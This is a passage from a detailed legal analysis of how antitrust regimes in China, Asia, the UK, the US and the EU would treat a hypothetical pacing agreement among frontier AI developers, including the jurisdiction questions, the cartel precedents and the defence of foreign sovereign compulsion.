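Under Article 56, the fine for carrying out a monopoly agreement is 1% to 10% of the company's sales in the previous year. The article does not specify whether this means Chinese or worldwide sales. *Cartel Enforcement Comes of Age in China* (Monaghan, 2013) interprets the same range in the original law as a share of worldwide turnover. On that reading, each of the four developers could be fined €400 million to €4 billion. If only Chinese sales count and a developer has none, the maximum is 5 million yuan, or roughly €600,000. For companies that conclude an agreement but never carry it out, the maximum is 3 million yuan.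 SAMR can multiply any of these fines by up to five in especially serious cases.

The Supreme People's Court's 2024 interpretation of the law for civil monopoly cases, *最高人民法院关于审理垄断民事纠纷案件适用法律若干问题的解释*, allows private claimants to sue with or without an earlier decision by the regulator, even if their contract contains an arbitration clause. Specialist intellectual property courts and certain intermediate courts hear these cases at first instance. They will not accept a claim that asks only for a declaration that the defendant's conduct is monopolistic, so a Chinese software company cannot seek that remedy on its own, although it might be the best one for a British company.

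For defendants abroad, the 2024 interpretation refers to the ordinary rules on foreign-related lawsuits. Lifang (2024), a Chinese law firm, explains that this gave claimants more possible links to China to rely on than an earlier draft did. Under those rules, it can be enough that the defendant has seizable property in China or that the dispute has some other "appropriate connection" with the country.

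The Supreme People's Court has used this flexibility mostly in disputes over standard-essential patents, which manufacturers must use to make products that work with a common technical standard. In 2021 it allowed the phone maker OPPO to sue Sharp of Japan in China over worldwide licence terms. China Justice Observer's *China’s Supreme Court Confirms Jurisdiction over SEP Global Rates* (2021) describes the court's test as a "proper connection" with China. That was a licensing case, but a later one involved competition law. Kangxin's *China has jurisdiction over SEP rates for foreign patent pools* (2024) reports that the court accepted jurisdiction over Access Advance, a US company that manages a pool of video patents, after the television maker TCL accused it of charging unfairly high prices.

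*China's top court warns SEP licensing contracts can be 'tools' for monopoly conduct* (MLex, January 2026) reported that the court had rejected another challenge to jurisdiction. The court reasoned that a dispute that arises while parties are negotiating or performing a contract isn't necessarily just about the contract.

OPPO and TCL needed foreign patents for products they already made. A Chinese company that has never been able to buy a US model can show only a weaker connection. It could argue that it suffered its loss in China because the better model never became available there. In *跨国侵权结果地的认定和管辖权行使*, a study of lawsuits over cross-border harm, Zhang (2023) criticises Chinese law for placing too few limits on jurisdiction based on where harm occurs, and recommends requiring foreseeability and a reasonable connection.

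Such claims remain uncommon. China Daily's *Courts vow to work harder to curb monopolistic behavior* (2025) reports that Chinese courts found monopolistic conduct in 31 cases in 2024, though that was a sharp increase from 2023.

### Cartels formed abroad

In January 2013 the NDRC imposed penalties totalling 353 million yuan (about $57 million) on six South Korean and Taiwanese makers of LCD panels, including Samsung and LG. According to Monaghan, the companies' representatives had met 53 times in Taiwan and South Korea between 2001 and 2006 to exchange information and discuss prices. The companies then sold about 5.1 million panels in mainland China on the basis of those discussions.

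The case is a weak precedent for Article 2 because the NDRC did not apply the Anti-Monopoly Law, which took effect in 2008, after the meetings had ended. The NDRC instead used the Price Law of 1998, which covers pricing conduct inside China and does not mention conduct abroad. In *Chinese Authorities Fine LCD Cartel in First Case Concerning Conduct Outside China*, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US government body, questioned the use of the Price Law and asked whether Chinese authorities would go beyond the text of their rules when this protected Chinese industry. Monaghan thought the NDRC had deliberately relied on the panels' sale or effects in China, which would be in line with practice elsewhere. Samsung said it would not appeal, and the objection seems never to have reached a court.

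Besides paying a fine, the panel makers had to refund 172 million yuan to Chinese television manufacturers and double the free warranty on panels in sets sold in China to 36 months. Chinese industry estimated that the longer warranty could save manufacturers 395 million yuan a year, more than all the financial penalties combined. The panel makers also promised to do their best to offer every customer the same chance to buy new and high-end products. A similar promise from the four developers could mean offering Chinese customers models they had decided to keep out of China.

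In August 2014, the NDRC applied the Anti-Monopoly Law to 12 Japanese makers of car parts and bearings. Xinhua's *Japanese auto parts suppliers fined over price monopoly* (2014) reports that the eight parts makers had met in Japan for ten years to coordinate their quotes for orders from the Chinese market, and that the four bearing makers had met in Japan and Shanghai. The fines came to 1.24 billion yuan ($201 million), but Hitachi and Nachi paid nothing because each was the first in its group to report the conduct.

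Cleary Gottlieb's *China's NDRC Targets Auto Industry* (2014) notes that the other parts makers paid fines of 4% to 8% of their relevant revenue in China. That practice undermines the reading that the fining rule covers worldwide revenue, though it doesn't bind SAMR.

Both cartels would also have met the EU's implementation test, since the companies agreed on prices abroad and then charged them to domestic customers. Every company in both cases sold in China. Merger control comes closer to covering companies that don't. Mondaq's *Non‑China Transactions in the Context of China's Newly Amended Anti‑Monopoly Law* explains that Article 2 can apply to mergers between foreign companies even if they have no commercial presence in China. In 2014, China vetoed the P3 alliance of three European shipping lines.

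### Nvidia, Qualcomm and Google

China's recent investigations of US technology companies may be a better guide to how SAMR would treat US AI developers, although they are not about cartels. The Nvidia investigation stems from the company's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company, which SAMR approved in April 2020 on seven conditions. Two are confidential, and the public ones include supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms. SAMR opened the investigation in December 2024 and nine months later made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions. In its filings, Nvidia links the findings to US export controls, which allow it to offer Chinese customers only weaker chips. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAMR had not published final conclusions as of 3 December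 2026.

The Qualcomm case also concerns an Israeli company, the car-chip maker Autotalks. Xinhua's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement activity* (2025) gives SAMR's version of events. In March 2024 SAMR told Qualcomm to submit the purchase for review, though it was below the usual thresholds. Qualcomm replied two days later that it would abandon the deal, then completed it in June 2025 without contacting SAMR. SAMR opened its case that October. Qualcomm had a lot to lose, since China provided $17.8 billion, or 46%, of its revenue in fiscal 2024, according to Caixin's *China Opens Antitrust Probe Into Qualcomm Over Israeli Chip Deal* (2025).

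SAMR announced an investigation of Google in February 2025, on the day new US tariffs on Chinese goods took effect. The Financial Times reported in September that China had dropped the investigation.

Critics see these cases as weapons in a trade dispute, and the timing supports this view. The Nvidia investigation began a week after Washington tightened its chip export controls. Bloomberg's *China Opens Antitrust Probe of Qualcomm’s Autotalks Deal* (2025) notes that the Qualcomm case began shortly before a meeting of the two countries' leaders. The strongest evidence is the trade deal the leaders reached, because a government can't normally offer to end a regulator's investigations in a trade negotiation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations with China* (2025) announced that China would end its antitrust and other investigations of US companies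 in the semiconductor supply chain, and described Chinese measures against such companies as "retaliation".

SAMR calls the Qualcomm investigation routine, and its account is hard to dismiss. It asked Qualcomm for a filing almost a year before the US tariffs of February 2025, and it says Qualcomm has acknowledged the facts. Nvidia accepted SAMR's conditions in 2020. The earlier cartel cases followed similar ones in the United States and the EU. At the time of the car-parts fines, the Macau Daily Times reported that the NDRC's spokesman denied the government was targeting foreigners.

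Both accounts can be correct. A real legal problem may give SAMR a case, while relations with Washington determine when it opens the case and whether it finishes it. A trade deal doesn't reliably end a case, since the Nvidia investigation was still unresolved more than a year after the White House's announcement. The danger for the four developers is that a signed pacing agreement would give SAMR a plausible case to open whenever it chose.

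### When the models are not on sale

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not list mainland China among the places where they offer their models. Chinese rules also generally require providers to register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. If all four developers had stayed out of China for such reasons before they signed the agreement, a three-month delay elsewhere would not directly deprive a bank in Shanghai of anything. The developers would need to show that each had decided independently to stay out.

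An agreement to stay out of China would be much worse for the four. Suppose they added a clause forbidding sales to Chinese companies because Chinese developers might copy the models. SAMR could treat the clause as a joint boycott, and the four would have intended its effect in China.

Even without such a clause, cloud services could link the agreement to China. When OpenAI cut off direct API access from China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside China. Suppose Chinese businesses spend 600 million yuan a year on the four developers' models through such services, in a Chinese market worth 60 billion. The release clause would delay new models for these customers too. Their spending is only 1% of the market, and the European Commission might struggle to call an effect of that size substantial, but Article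 2 doesn't require a substantial effect.

Open-weight models would be a more direct link, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the model. OpenAI, Google and Meta have published such models, and Chinese companies can use them without a contract. The release clause covers every new model worldwide, so it would delay new open-weight models too. A Chinese start-up that builds a product on one would lose three months, even if the developers earn nothing from free downloads, as they could argue.

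Business customers outside China give SAMR a weaker case. A Shenzhen phone maker might use a US model in phones it sells in Brazil. The delay would hurt a Chinese company, but the affected competition would be in Brazil, and Article 2 protects competition in China. The case would be stronger if the company used the same model to design phones for its home market. Some of these customers may not exist, because Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

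SAMR could also argue that the training clause weakens competition among Chinese developers. They compete with US labs in other countries, and if those labs slow down, Chinese developers may feel less pressure to improve the models they sell at home. But this depends on how the Chinese developers respond, and they might just as well speed up to overtake their rivals. A US slowdown would also help them catch up, so the Chinese government would have little economic reason to stop it, though it might find the case useful in a trade dispute.

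The incident and testing clauses have even less effect in China. Chinese developers who don't receive the incident reports might know less about dangerous behaviour, but a competitor doesn't normally have to share its safety research with everyone.

Given these links, a Chinese case against the release clause is possible, especially if the clause delays open-weight models, but a case against the training clause is speculative.

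### If a Chinese developer signs

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou joins the agreement as a fifth party, with sales of 18 billion yuan in the same 60-billion-yuan market. It would hold back models from Chinese customers and limit its training runs in Chinese data centres. The first half of Article 2, on economic activities inside China, would cover much of this conduct, so SAMR would no longer have to trace effects from California. SAMR could also collect a fine of 1% to 10% of the developer's Chinese sales, or 180 million to 1.8 billion yuan.

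The four US developers would be worse off too, even if they still sold nothing in China, because they would now be parties to an agreement that delays the products of a company with 30% of the Chinese market. They could argue that competition there hasn't suffered much, because the Hangzhou developer never competed with them in China and its Chinese rivals remain free to overtake it. That argument would be much weaker if two Chinese developers signed, because each would be promising to slow down only if its domestic rival did.

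A Chinese signatory might also make an exemption easier to obtain. Article 20 allows exemptions for agreements that protect legitimate interests in foreign trade or economic cooperation with foreign partners, and parties relying on this ground don't have to prove that competition remains or that consumers benefit. An international safety agreement could arguably qualify, but presumably only if the Chinese government supported it, because China's regulator would decide which interests were legitimate.

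The Hangzhou developer would also have to consider other countries' laws. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published compliance guidelines for Chinese companies with business abroad, *企业境外反垄断合规指引* (2021), which warn that most jurisdictions apply their competition laws to foreign conduct that restricts competition in their own markets. They also cover companies that operate only in China but may affect markets elsewhere. China has blocking rules against foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial, but after giving this advice SAMR could hardly object to effects-based jurisdiction as such. If the developer argued that Beijing had ordered it to sign, it would be raising the same defence that Chinese vitamin C exporters tried in the US courts.

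### Korea, Japan and India

US developers sell openly in South Korea, Japan and India, so establishing jurisdiction there should be easier than in China. Article 3 of South Korea's Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act covers conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. Its wording is as broad as China's, but in 2014 the Supreme Court of Korea, ruling on an air cargo cartel, limited it to direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. Japan's Antimonopoly Act has no article on conduct abroad, so the authorities rely on Article 2(6), which defines an unlawful cartel by its substantial restraint of competition, and Article 3, which bans such cartels. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Japan applied these articles to a price cartel that makers of television tubes had formed abroad. Most of the buyers were Southeast Asian subsidiaries and contractors of Japanese television companies,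 but the court applied the Act because the Japanese companies had negotiated the terms. If Chinese courts adopted that reasoning, the Shenzhen phone maker's foreign purchases might count after all. Section 32 of India's Competition Act 2002 lets the Competition Commission of India investigate an agreement made abroad, even between foreign companies, if it has or is likely to have an "appreciable adverse effect on competition" in India. Section 3 presumes such an effect when competitors limit "technical development", so the four developers would have to show that their training clause does no appreciable harm to competition there.

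## Testing a defence based on government involvement

Once an authority has jurisdiction over the four-developer agreement, the developers may argue that a government was involved in it. Foreign sovereign compulsion is the defence that another state's law required the conduct and left the company no choice. EU courts call it state coercion or state compulsion.

Governments can be involved in an agreement to very different degrees:

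1. **Attendance:** officials host the companies' meeting or sit in on it.
2. **Encouragement:** officials urge the companies to agree.
3. **Approval:** a regulator reviews the agreement and accepts it.
4. **Antitrust waiver:** the government promises not to apply its own competition law.
5. **Legal order:** a statute, regulation or court order requires the conduct and punishes refusal.

The defence normally requires a legal order. If a government has only approved the agreement or waived its own law, a developer can still leave the agreement and release a model without breaking any law.

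### The Ladbroke test

The EU's test comes from a dispute over French legislation that gave one association exclusive rights over pooled betting on horses. Ladbroke, an English company, complained to the Commission in 1989. The Court of Justice held in 1997 that the competition rules cover only conduct that companies engage in on their own initiative. The rules don't apply if national law requires the conduct, or if the legal framework "itself eliminates any possibility of competitive activity".

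A company can rely on informal government pressure as a defence even if no binding rule required its conduct. Under the General Court's 2022 judgment in *Singapore Airlines*, the company must prove with objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the authorities imposed the conduct through "irresistible pressures", such as a threat of state measures likely to cause it substantial losses.

The European Court of Justice's judgment in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) shows how heavy regulation can still leave room for competition. A 1923 royal decree gave a consortium of Italian match manufacturers the exclusive right to make and sell matches in Italy. Membership was compulsory for decades, and the finance ministry set the price. But a committee divided production among the members, manufacturers held four of its five seats, and the law set no criteria for the division. The Italian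 competition authority found that members also traded quotas among themselves, which the law had not provided for. The Court left the final assessment to the Italian court but stressed that a fixed price does not rule out all competition.

The judgment also bars authorities from punishing companies for past conduct that national law required. If the law only encouraged the conduct or made it easier, authorities can punish the companies, but the law counts as a mitigating factor. In either case, a national competition authority must set aside the offending law, and the companies lose their protection once its decision to do so is final. Until then, as Temple Lang (2004) explains, they have no duty to disobey the law.

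An Italian authority must disregard Italian law that conflicts with EU law, because EU law takes priority over it. EU law has no such priority over a US statute, so a US statute could not obviously be set aside in the same way. A real US order might therefore protect the four developers for as long as it remained in force.

### The airlines' foreign regulators

Several members of the air cargo cartel said that governments outside the EU had required them to coordinate their surcharges. The Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in Lufthansa's case that the Commission examined the rules of seven countries and decided that the airlines had not proved duress.

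Singapore Airlines asked for a more lenient test when the state involved is outside the EU. It argued that the EU can forbid its own members to favour cartels but not Japan, and that the line between encouragement and compulsion is often blurred in other legal cultures. The General Court rejected both points. The defence exists because the company had no freedom to act, and a state's rule restricts that freedom equally whether the state is inside or outside the EU.

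The airline's second point deserved more sympathy than it got. When regulators govern by hints, a company that ignores one may suffer for it later, but the threat is rarely put in writing. The company could in theory argue that it faced "irresistible pressures", but the evidence required may not exist.

In 2009, Hong Kong's aviation regulator wrote to the Commission that it had "mandated and required" the participating airlines to charge the surcharge it had approved. The General Court read the letter as setting conditions only for airlines that had chosen to apply together for a surcharge linked to a fuel index. Each airline could still have applied alone for a fixed surcharge, so Hong Kong had not forced them to talk to one another.

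The evidence on Japan was weaker. One airline said the regulator had required coordination. Cathay Pacific recalled only that officials thought it "would be preferable", and Lufthansa said the ministry had recommended a uniform line. The court gave these statements little weight because companies under investigation had made them orally, years later, with no documents from the time to support them.

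Only SAS Cargo had any success with the defence. According to Macfarlanes, it won on routes from Thailand because the Thai aviation department had set the surcharge rate. Singapore Airlines also relied on Thai regulation but lost, apparently because the only document it had filed about the department's alleged 2005 decision on rates was another airline's statement.

SAS Cargo also argued on appeal that regulation or encouragement by a non-EU state should be enough. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the Court answered on 26 February 2026 that companies must prove that foreign legislation "had not encouraged them but obliged them".

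The regulators' involvement did reduce the fines. In *Airfreight*, the Commission took 15% off for what it called the general regulatory environment, a reduction that Truxal and Harris discuss. On a fine of €1 billion, the same discount would save an AI developer €150 million.

### Permission under US export law

The wood pulp producers had relied on the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918. This US statute exempts export associations from much of US antitrust law, provided that they don't restrain trade inside the United States or harm American competitors' exports. KEA, the pulp exporters' association, was registered under the Act. Its members argued that the Community would be interfering with US policy by punishing conduct that Congress had chosen to allow.

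In 1988 the Court of Justice found no contradiction between the two laws. The Act exempted export cartels but did not require anyone to form one, so the producers could have obeyed both laws by competing. The Court added that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them.

An antitrust waiver does not bind authorities in Brussels, London or Beijing, because a government that grants one decides only how to use its own law. A waiver also weakens a claim that the government compelled the conduct, because a company that needs permission to do something is usually free not to do it.

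### Orders from other governments in US courts

US courts face the reverse of this problem when a foreign government backs an agreement. For example, the Chinese government might order the Hangzhou developer to join the four-developer agreement, and an American customer might then sue the developer under the Sherman Act.

In *Continental Ore v. Union Carbide* (1962), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a government appointment as a defence. During the Second World War, the Canadian government had made a Union Carbide subsidiary its exclusive agent for buying vanadium for Canadian industry. Continental Ore, a competing supplier, claimed that the subsidiary had used this position to shut it out of the Canadian market. The Court found nothing to indicate that Canadian law had compelled the subsidiary to discriminate, or that any official had approved of it doing so.

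The defence succeeded in *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970). Suppliers refused to sell Interamerican Venezuelan crude oil for a refinery in New Jersey because the Venezuelan government had forbidden them to. A federal court in Delaware ruled for the suppliers, reasoning that companies have no choice but to obey when a state compels a trade practice. The court would not consider whether the order was valid under Venezuelan law, but it noted that nothing suggested the oil companies had procured it. A developer that privately asked a foreign ministry to order it into a cartel would have a weaker case, though publicly supporting a general safety law is very different from seeking such an order.

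The US antitrust agencies add two conditions in their guidelines on international enforcement. Refusing to comply with the foreign government must expose the company to severe sanctions, and the company must normally be able to carry out the required conduct entirely within that government's territory. The second condition could rule out the defence for limits on AI training. If the UK ordered the four developers to limit training runs in Virginia, the US agencies would probably not recognise the order as a defence, however severe the British penalties were.

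### The vitamin C cartel

The longest test of the defence in US courts began in 2005, when American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and limiting exports. According to the courts, the price had risen from about $2.50 a kilogram in December 2001 to as much as $15 one year later. The makers did not deny coordinating. According to Jones Day's *The Cost of Doing Business*, they claimed that Chinese law required them to coordinate prices and export volumes.

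China's Ministry of Commerce supported the vitamin C makers. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2018) describes a brief to the trial court in which the Chinese government stated that it had required the makers to adhere to a price regime. The buyers had evidence against this. The makers' trade chamber had announced that its members had restrained themselves without government intervention, and China had told the World Trade Organization that it stopped administering vitamin C exports at the end of 2001.

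The trial court examined Chinese law itself and did not accept the ministry's account. A jury found for the buyers in 2013, and the court tripled the damages, bringing the judgment to about $147 million.

In 2016 the Second Circuit reversed the trial court's decision, holding that the court should not have made its own inquiry. WordDisk's *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceuticals* explains that, under this ruling, the trial court should have deferred to China's account of its own law if that account was reasonable. The makers' defence then depended almost entirely on what their government was willing to say.

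In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a court must give a foreign government's statement about its own law "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive. The weight it deserves depends on factors such as its clarity and support, its context and purpose, the transparency of the foreign legal system, and whether the government has said something different before.

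The case went back to the Second Circuit, where the makers won again in August 2021. Two of the three judges weighed China's statement with the underlying documents and concluded that Chinese law had required the makers to coordinate. Customs would not clear vitamin C for export unless the trade chamber had stamped the contract to show that the price met the agreed minimum. The court ordered the case dismissed, sixteen years after it began. The formal ground was comity, which applied because the compulsion created a true conflict between Chinese and US law.

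The majority did not object to the makers agreeing the minimum price among themselves. An EU court probably would have, given how the Court of Justice treated the Italian match makers' power to divide their quotas. The same order to coordinate could therefore protect a company from liability in a US court but not in an EU one.

### Britain, China and South Korea

Schedule 3 to the UK's Competition Act 1998 excludes an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition to the extent that the parties made it to comply with a legal requirement. The schedule defines a legal requirement by reference to legislation in force in the UK, so a US statute or court order would not count.

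Foreign law could still help the developers through older EU judgments, which UK courts must normally follow under section 60A. These include *Ladbroke* and a 2003 General Court ruling that applied the principles in *Ladbroke* to non-EU states. The CMA might reply that Parliament deliberately limited the exclusion to British requirements. The developers seem to have a slightly better argument, which is that the exclusion matters only once the prohibition applies, and that a company with no freedom to act has not made an agreement of its own.

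China's Anti-Monopoly Law has no defence for conduct ordered by a foreign state. Even when a Chinese authority abuses its power to force a company into a monopoly agreement, SAMR's rules on such agreements offer only a lighter penalty, and the company must prove the abuse. A developer relying on a US statute would have to persuade SAMR to use its discretion, which could be hard during a trade dispute.

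South Korea's Supreme Court has been more open to this defence. In its 2014 air cargo ruling, it accepted that Korean competition law may have to give way if a company can't comply with both it and a foreign law, and the need to respect the foreign law clearly outweighs the need to regulate. Japan's approval of the airlines' surcharges did not meet that standard.

### The Accord and the Paris Call

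The White House Accord involves attendance and encouragement. Mascellino reports that Trump described it as "morally binding", but this doesn't help the companies. The defence depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the Accord provides no penalty.

If the Commission investigated the regular meetings under the Accord, and the White House sent it a letter claiming that the companies had to attend, the Commission would compare the letter with the text, as it did with Hong Kong's. Trump's remark that AI companies should police themselves would also damage the claim, much as China's statement to the World Trade Organization damaged the vitamin C makers' claim.

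The president's signature would not protect the companies under US law either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not protect the companies, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain immunity.

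A developer could argue that it faced irresistible pressure if the government backed the Accord with a serious threat, such as a written warning that the developer would lose €5 billion of federal contracts unless it accepted a common release date. The developer would still need to show that the government had demanded the coordination itself, since a demand for safer models would leave each company free to choose its own date.

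On 9 November 2026 six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common risk limits. The Call is also government encouragement, and France's signature does not change the analysis for the companies. However, the European Court of Justice held in the matches case that a member state breaks EU law if it requires or favours agreements contrary to Article 101. If the companies used the Call to agree on launch dates, both they and the French government could be in breach. The alerts resemble the incident clause, which probably needs no defence.

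### A waiver or a Defense Production Act agreement

How well the waiver that Amodei requested in September would protect developers in the United States depends on who granted it. A promise from the Justice Department would not stop state attorneys-general or private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress could. Neither would protect the developers abroad. In 1988 the European Court of Justice rejected wood pulp producers' reliance on a US antitrust exemption because it permitted their export cartel but did not require it.

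In the air cargo case, one airline said that Japan's regulator had directed carriers to apply for immunity under Japanese competition law. That evidence did not persuade the General Court that Japan had imposed the coordination.

Developers could get domestic protection without a new statute through section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. It allows the president or a delegated official to bring competitors together to draw up a voluntary agreement for national defence, a term that covers some civilian emergencies. The attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Participants then have a defence under US antitrust law for actions within the agreement's terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 for an agreement among suppliers of medical equipment.

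Such an agreement combines approval with an antitrust waiver. Because officials supervise the meetings and the government keeps records, companies would have much better evidence to defend the agreement than they would for a private pact. But companies join by choice, and the statute itself calls the agreement voluntary. That wording alone would be enough for a European authority to reject a claim of compulsion.

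Other parts of the Act do allow the government to give orders. If it ordered each developer to report dangerous incidents to a federal agency, a developer that did so would be obeying the law. The order would not cover sending the same report to three competitors unless it also required that.

### Speed limits set by law

A statute of the kind Amodei proposed in November would be a legal order and could support the defence, but how much protection it gave would depend on its terms.

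Suppose Congress lets each developer triple its training compute every year, while the four-developer agreement allows only doubling. After two years, a developer that starts with 100 units may use 900 under the statute but only 400 under the agreement. The statute prevents developers from using more than 900 units, but the developers themselves agreed to the lower limit of 400.

The statute might instead cap the four companies at 1,600 units in total and tell them to divide these among themselves. If they chose 400 each, the arrangement would closely resemble the match makers' quotas. They would be safer if a federal agency set each company's figure.

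The territory a law covers also matters. A limit on training in the United States affects the model that every customer receives, including the bank in Frankfurt, so a developer can't obey it for Americans only. But a statute that just delayed releases in the United States would leave each developer free to launch in Europe. If all four developers also held their models back in Europe because they had agreed to, US law would not have compelled that part of the delay.

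With a well-drafted statute, most of the legal risk comes from whatever the developers add to it.

### A court-ordered halt

Claims Journal reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. If the court granted an injunction, each defendant would risk contempt of court by continuing, so it could say that it stopped because of the court's order. Under the *Ladbroke* test, the injunction should be as strong a defence as a statute for the conduct it covers.

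A settlement would leave the five companies in a weaker position than fighting the case and losing. If they ended the case by promising to stop together, they would have chosen the terms, and a judge who approved the settlement would not necessarily have compelled them to do anything. The EU courts have upheld large fines on drug companies for settling patent disputes on terms that kept cheaper medicines off the market, so making a promise to end a lawsuit is not a defence in itself.

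### If a treaty binds the EU

If the United States, China and the EU signed a treaty limiting the growth of training compute, the EU's founding treaties would make it binding on EU institutions and member states. The EU would usually have to pass a further law to bind companies. Once it did, a developer that kept to the limit would be obeying EU law.

The EU has done this before. It is a party to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it carried out its obligations partly through regulations that set quotas for producers. The producers reduced their output together without needing an agreement among themselves.

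A treaty that only told governments to encourage industry agreements would give developers a weaker defence. International agreements rank below the founding treaties in EU law, so Article 101 would still apply to whatever the developers agreed. But once the EU had promised to promote slower development, the Commission would find it awkward to deny that it benefits the public, and developers could use the treaty to support an exemption under Article 101(3).

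If only the United States and China signed, the treaty would give the developers no defence under EU competition law, and they would have to rely on the US law that put it into effect. Where a treaty binds the UK, ministers can use Schedule 3 to the Competition Act 1998 to exclude an agreement from the Chapter I prohibition to avoid a conflict with the country's international obligations.

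## Handling authorities that disagree

Developers that can't show a government forced them into an agreement may still argue that one authority should decline to act because another country has accepted the agreement or has a stronger interest in it. That argument rarely helps a company that can satisfy both authorities by leaving the agreement.

### What enforcers said in 2026

On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration viewed the request for a waiver. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would shield established companies from new competitors. He called this his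 personal opinion and said that President Trump would set AI policy.

Trump's view probably matters more than Ferguson's. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is. If the president changed his mind about pacing, both agencies might soon follow.

Two senior figures in Brussels took different positions within two days. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed an AI slowdown. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she promised to discuss with the major labs how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", but she gave no date and named no companies. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she pledged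 closer safety cooperation with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries.

The next day Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, spoke at a conference in New York. According to an extract published by the European Commission, she said a key focus of enforcement was stopping big technology companies "from leveraging their dominance of the past into AI". Law360's headline, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, sums up her position, though she also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. If Ribera thinks competition makes AI safer, it will be hard to persuade her that a pacing agreement deserves an exemption. MLex (2026) reports that in June she had cited US moves to block access to an Anthropic product as a reason for Europe to seek technological sovereignty. Under the release clause, four US companies and their evaluator would make a similar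 decision about access.

Von der Leyen's support has some value for the developers, because the commissioners decide competition cases together and Ribera can't impose a fine alone. But an invitation to talk doesn't compel anyone to agree.

Law360 also reports that a top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. This remark is compatible with Ferguson's, though it sounds friendlier. Ferguson objected to an exemption, while the other official left open how the agencies would treat a particular project.

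The administration was no more receptive in October. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. (In business, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.) In his essay, Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver.

Some European AI companies share the administration's suspicion. *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that Mistral and others accused US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Competitors often bring cases to the Commission's attention, so Paris-based Mistral would be a likely complainant against a pacing agreement among US companies.

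Outside government, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted the US agencies to issue guidance. One doubted that the agencies could weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against a professional society of engineers. The society had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect public safety.

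No competition authority appears to have said whether any particular AI safety agreement is lawful. The most recent meeting of enforcers, the G7 competition summit in Paris on 4 December, was about key inputs into AI rather than safety agreements, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So far the authorities differ in attitude, and that difference could narrow or widen once they review a specific agreement.

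### Permitted in one country, forbidden in another

Disagreements between authorities can take three forms:

- **Permission against prohibition:** one authority permits what another forbids.
- **True conflict:** one state's law requires what another's forbids.
- **Incompatible remedies:** two authorities both find a problem but order changes that a company can't make together.

By far the most common disagreement is between an authority that permits something and one that prohibits it, because competition laws differ and most of them permit far more than they require. If Congress exempts the release clause and the European Commission prohibits it, the four developers can obey both by dropping the clause, since an exemption doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model. This would still be true if the UK, Japan and South Korea had also approved the clause.

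The EU has no advance exemption to match a US waiver. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that the soft safe harbour it has since created for standards among competitors covers only sustainability. If the US did grant a waiver, the developers would therefore have advance clearance there but not in the EU.

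The leading US case is *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs claimed that US insurers and London reinsurers had conspired to restrict the liability cover available to American businesses. The London reinsurers had allegedly agreed to refuse reinsurance for certain US risks, including pollution. They replied that Parliament had set up a full regulatory system for the London market and that their conduct was lawful under it. The British government supported them.

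The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the two laws did not conflict. Justice Souter reasoned that laws do not conflict where a company "can comply with the laws of both" states. British law did not require the reinsurers to refuse cover, so they could have obeyed both laws by offering it. The Court of Justice had used the same reasoning about US export associations in *Wood Pulp* five years earlier.

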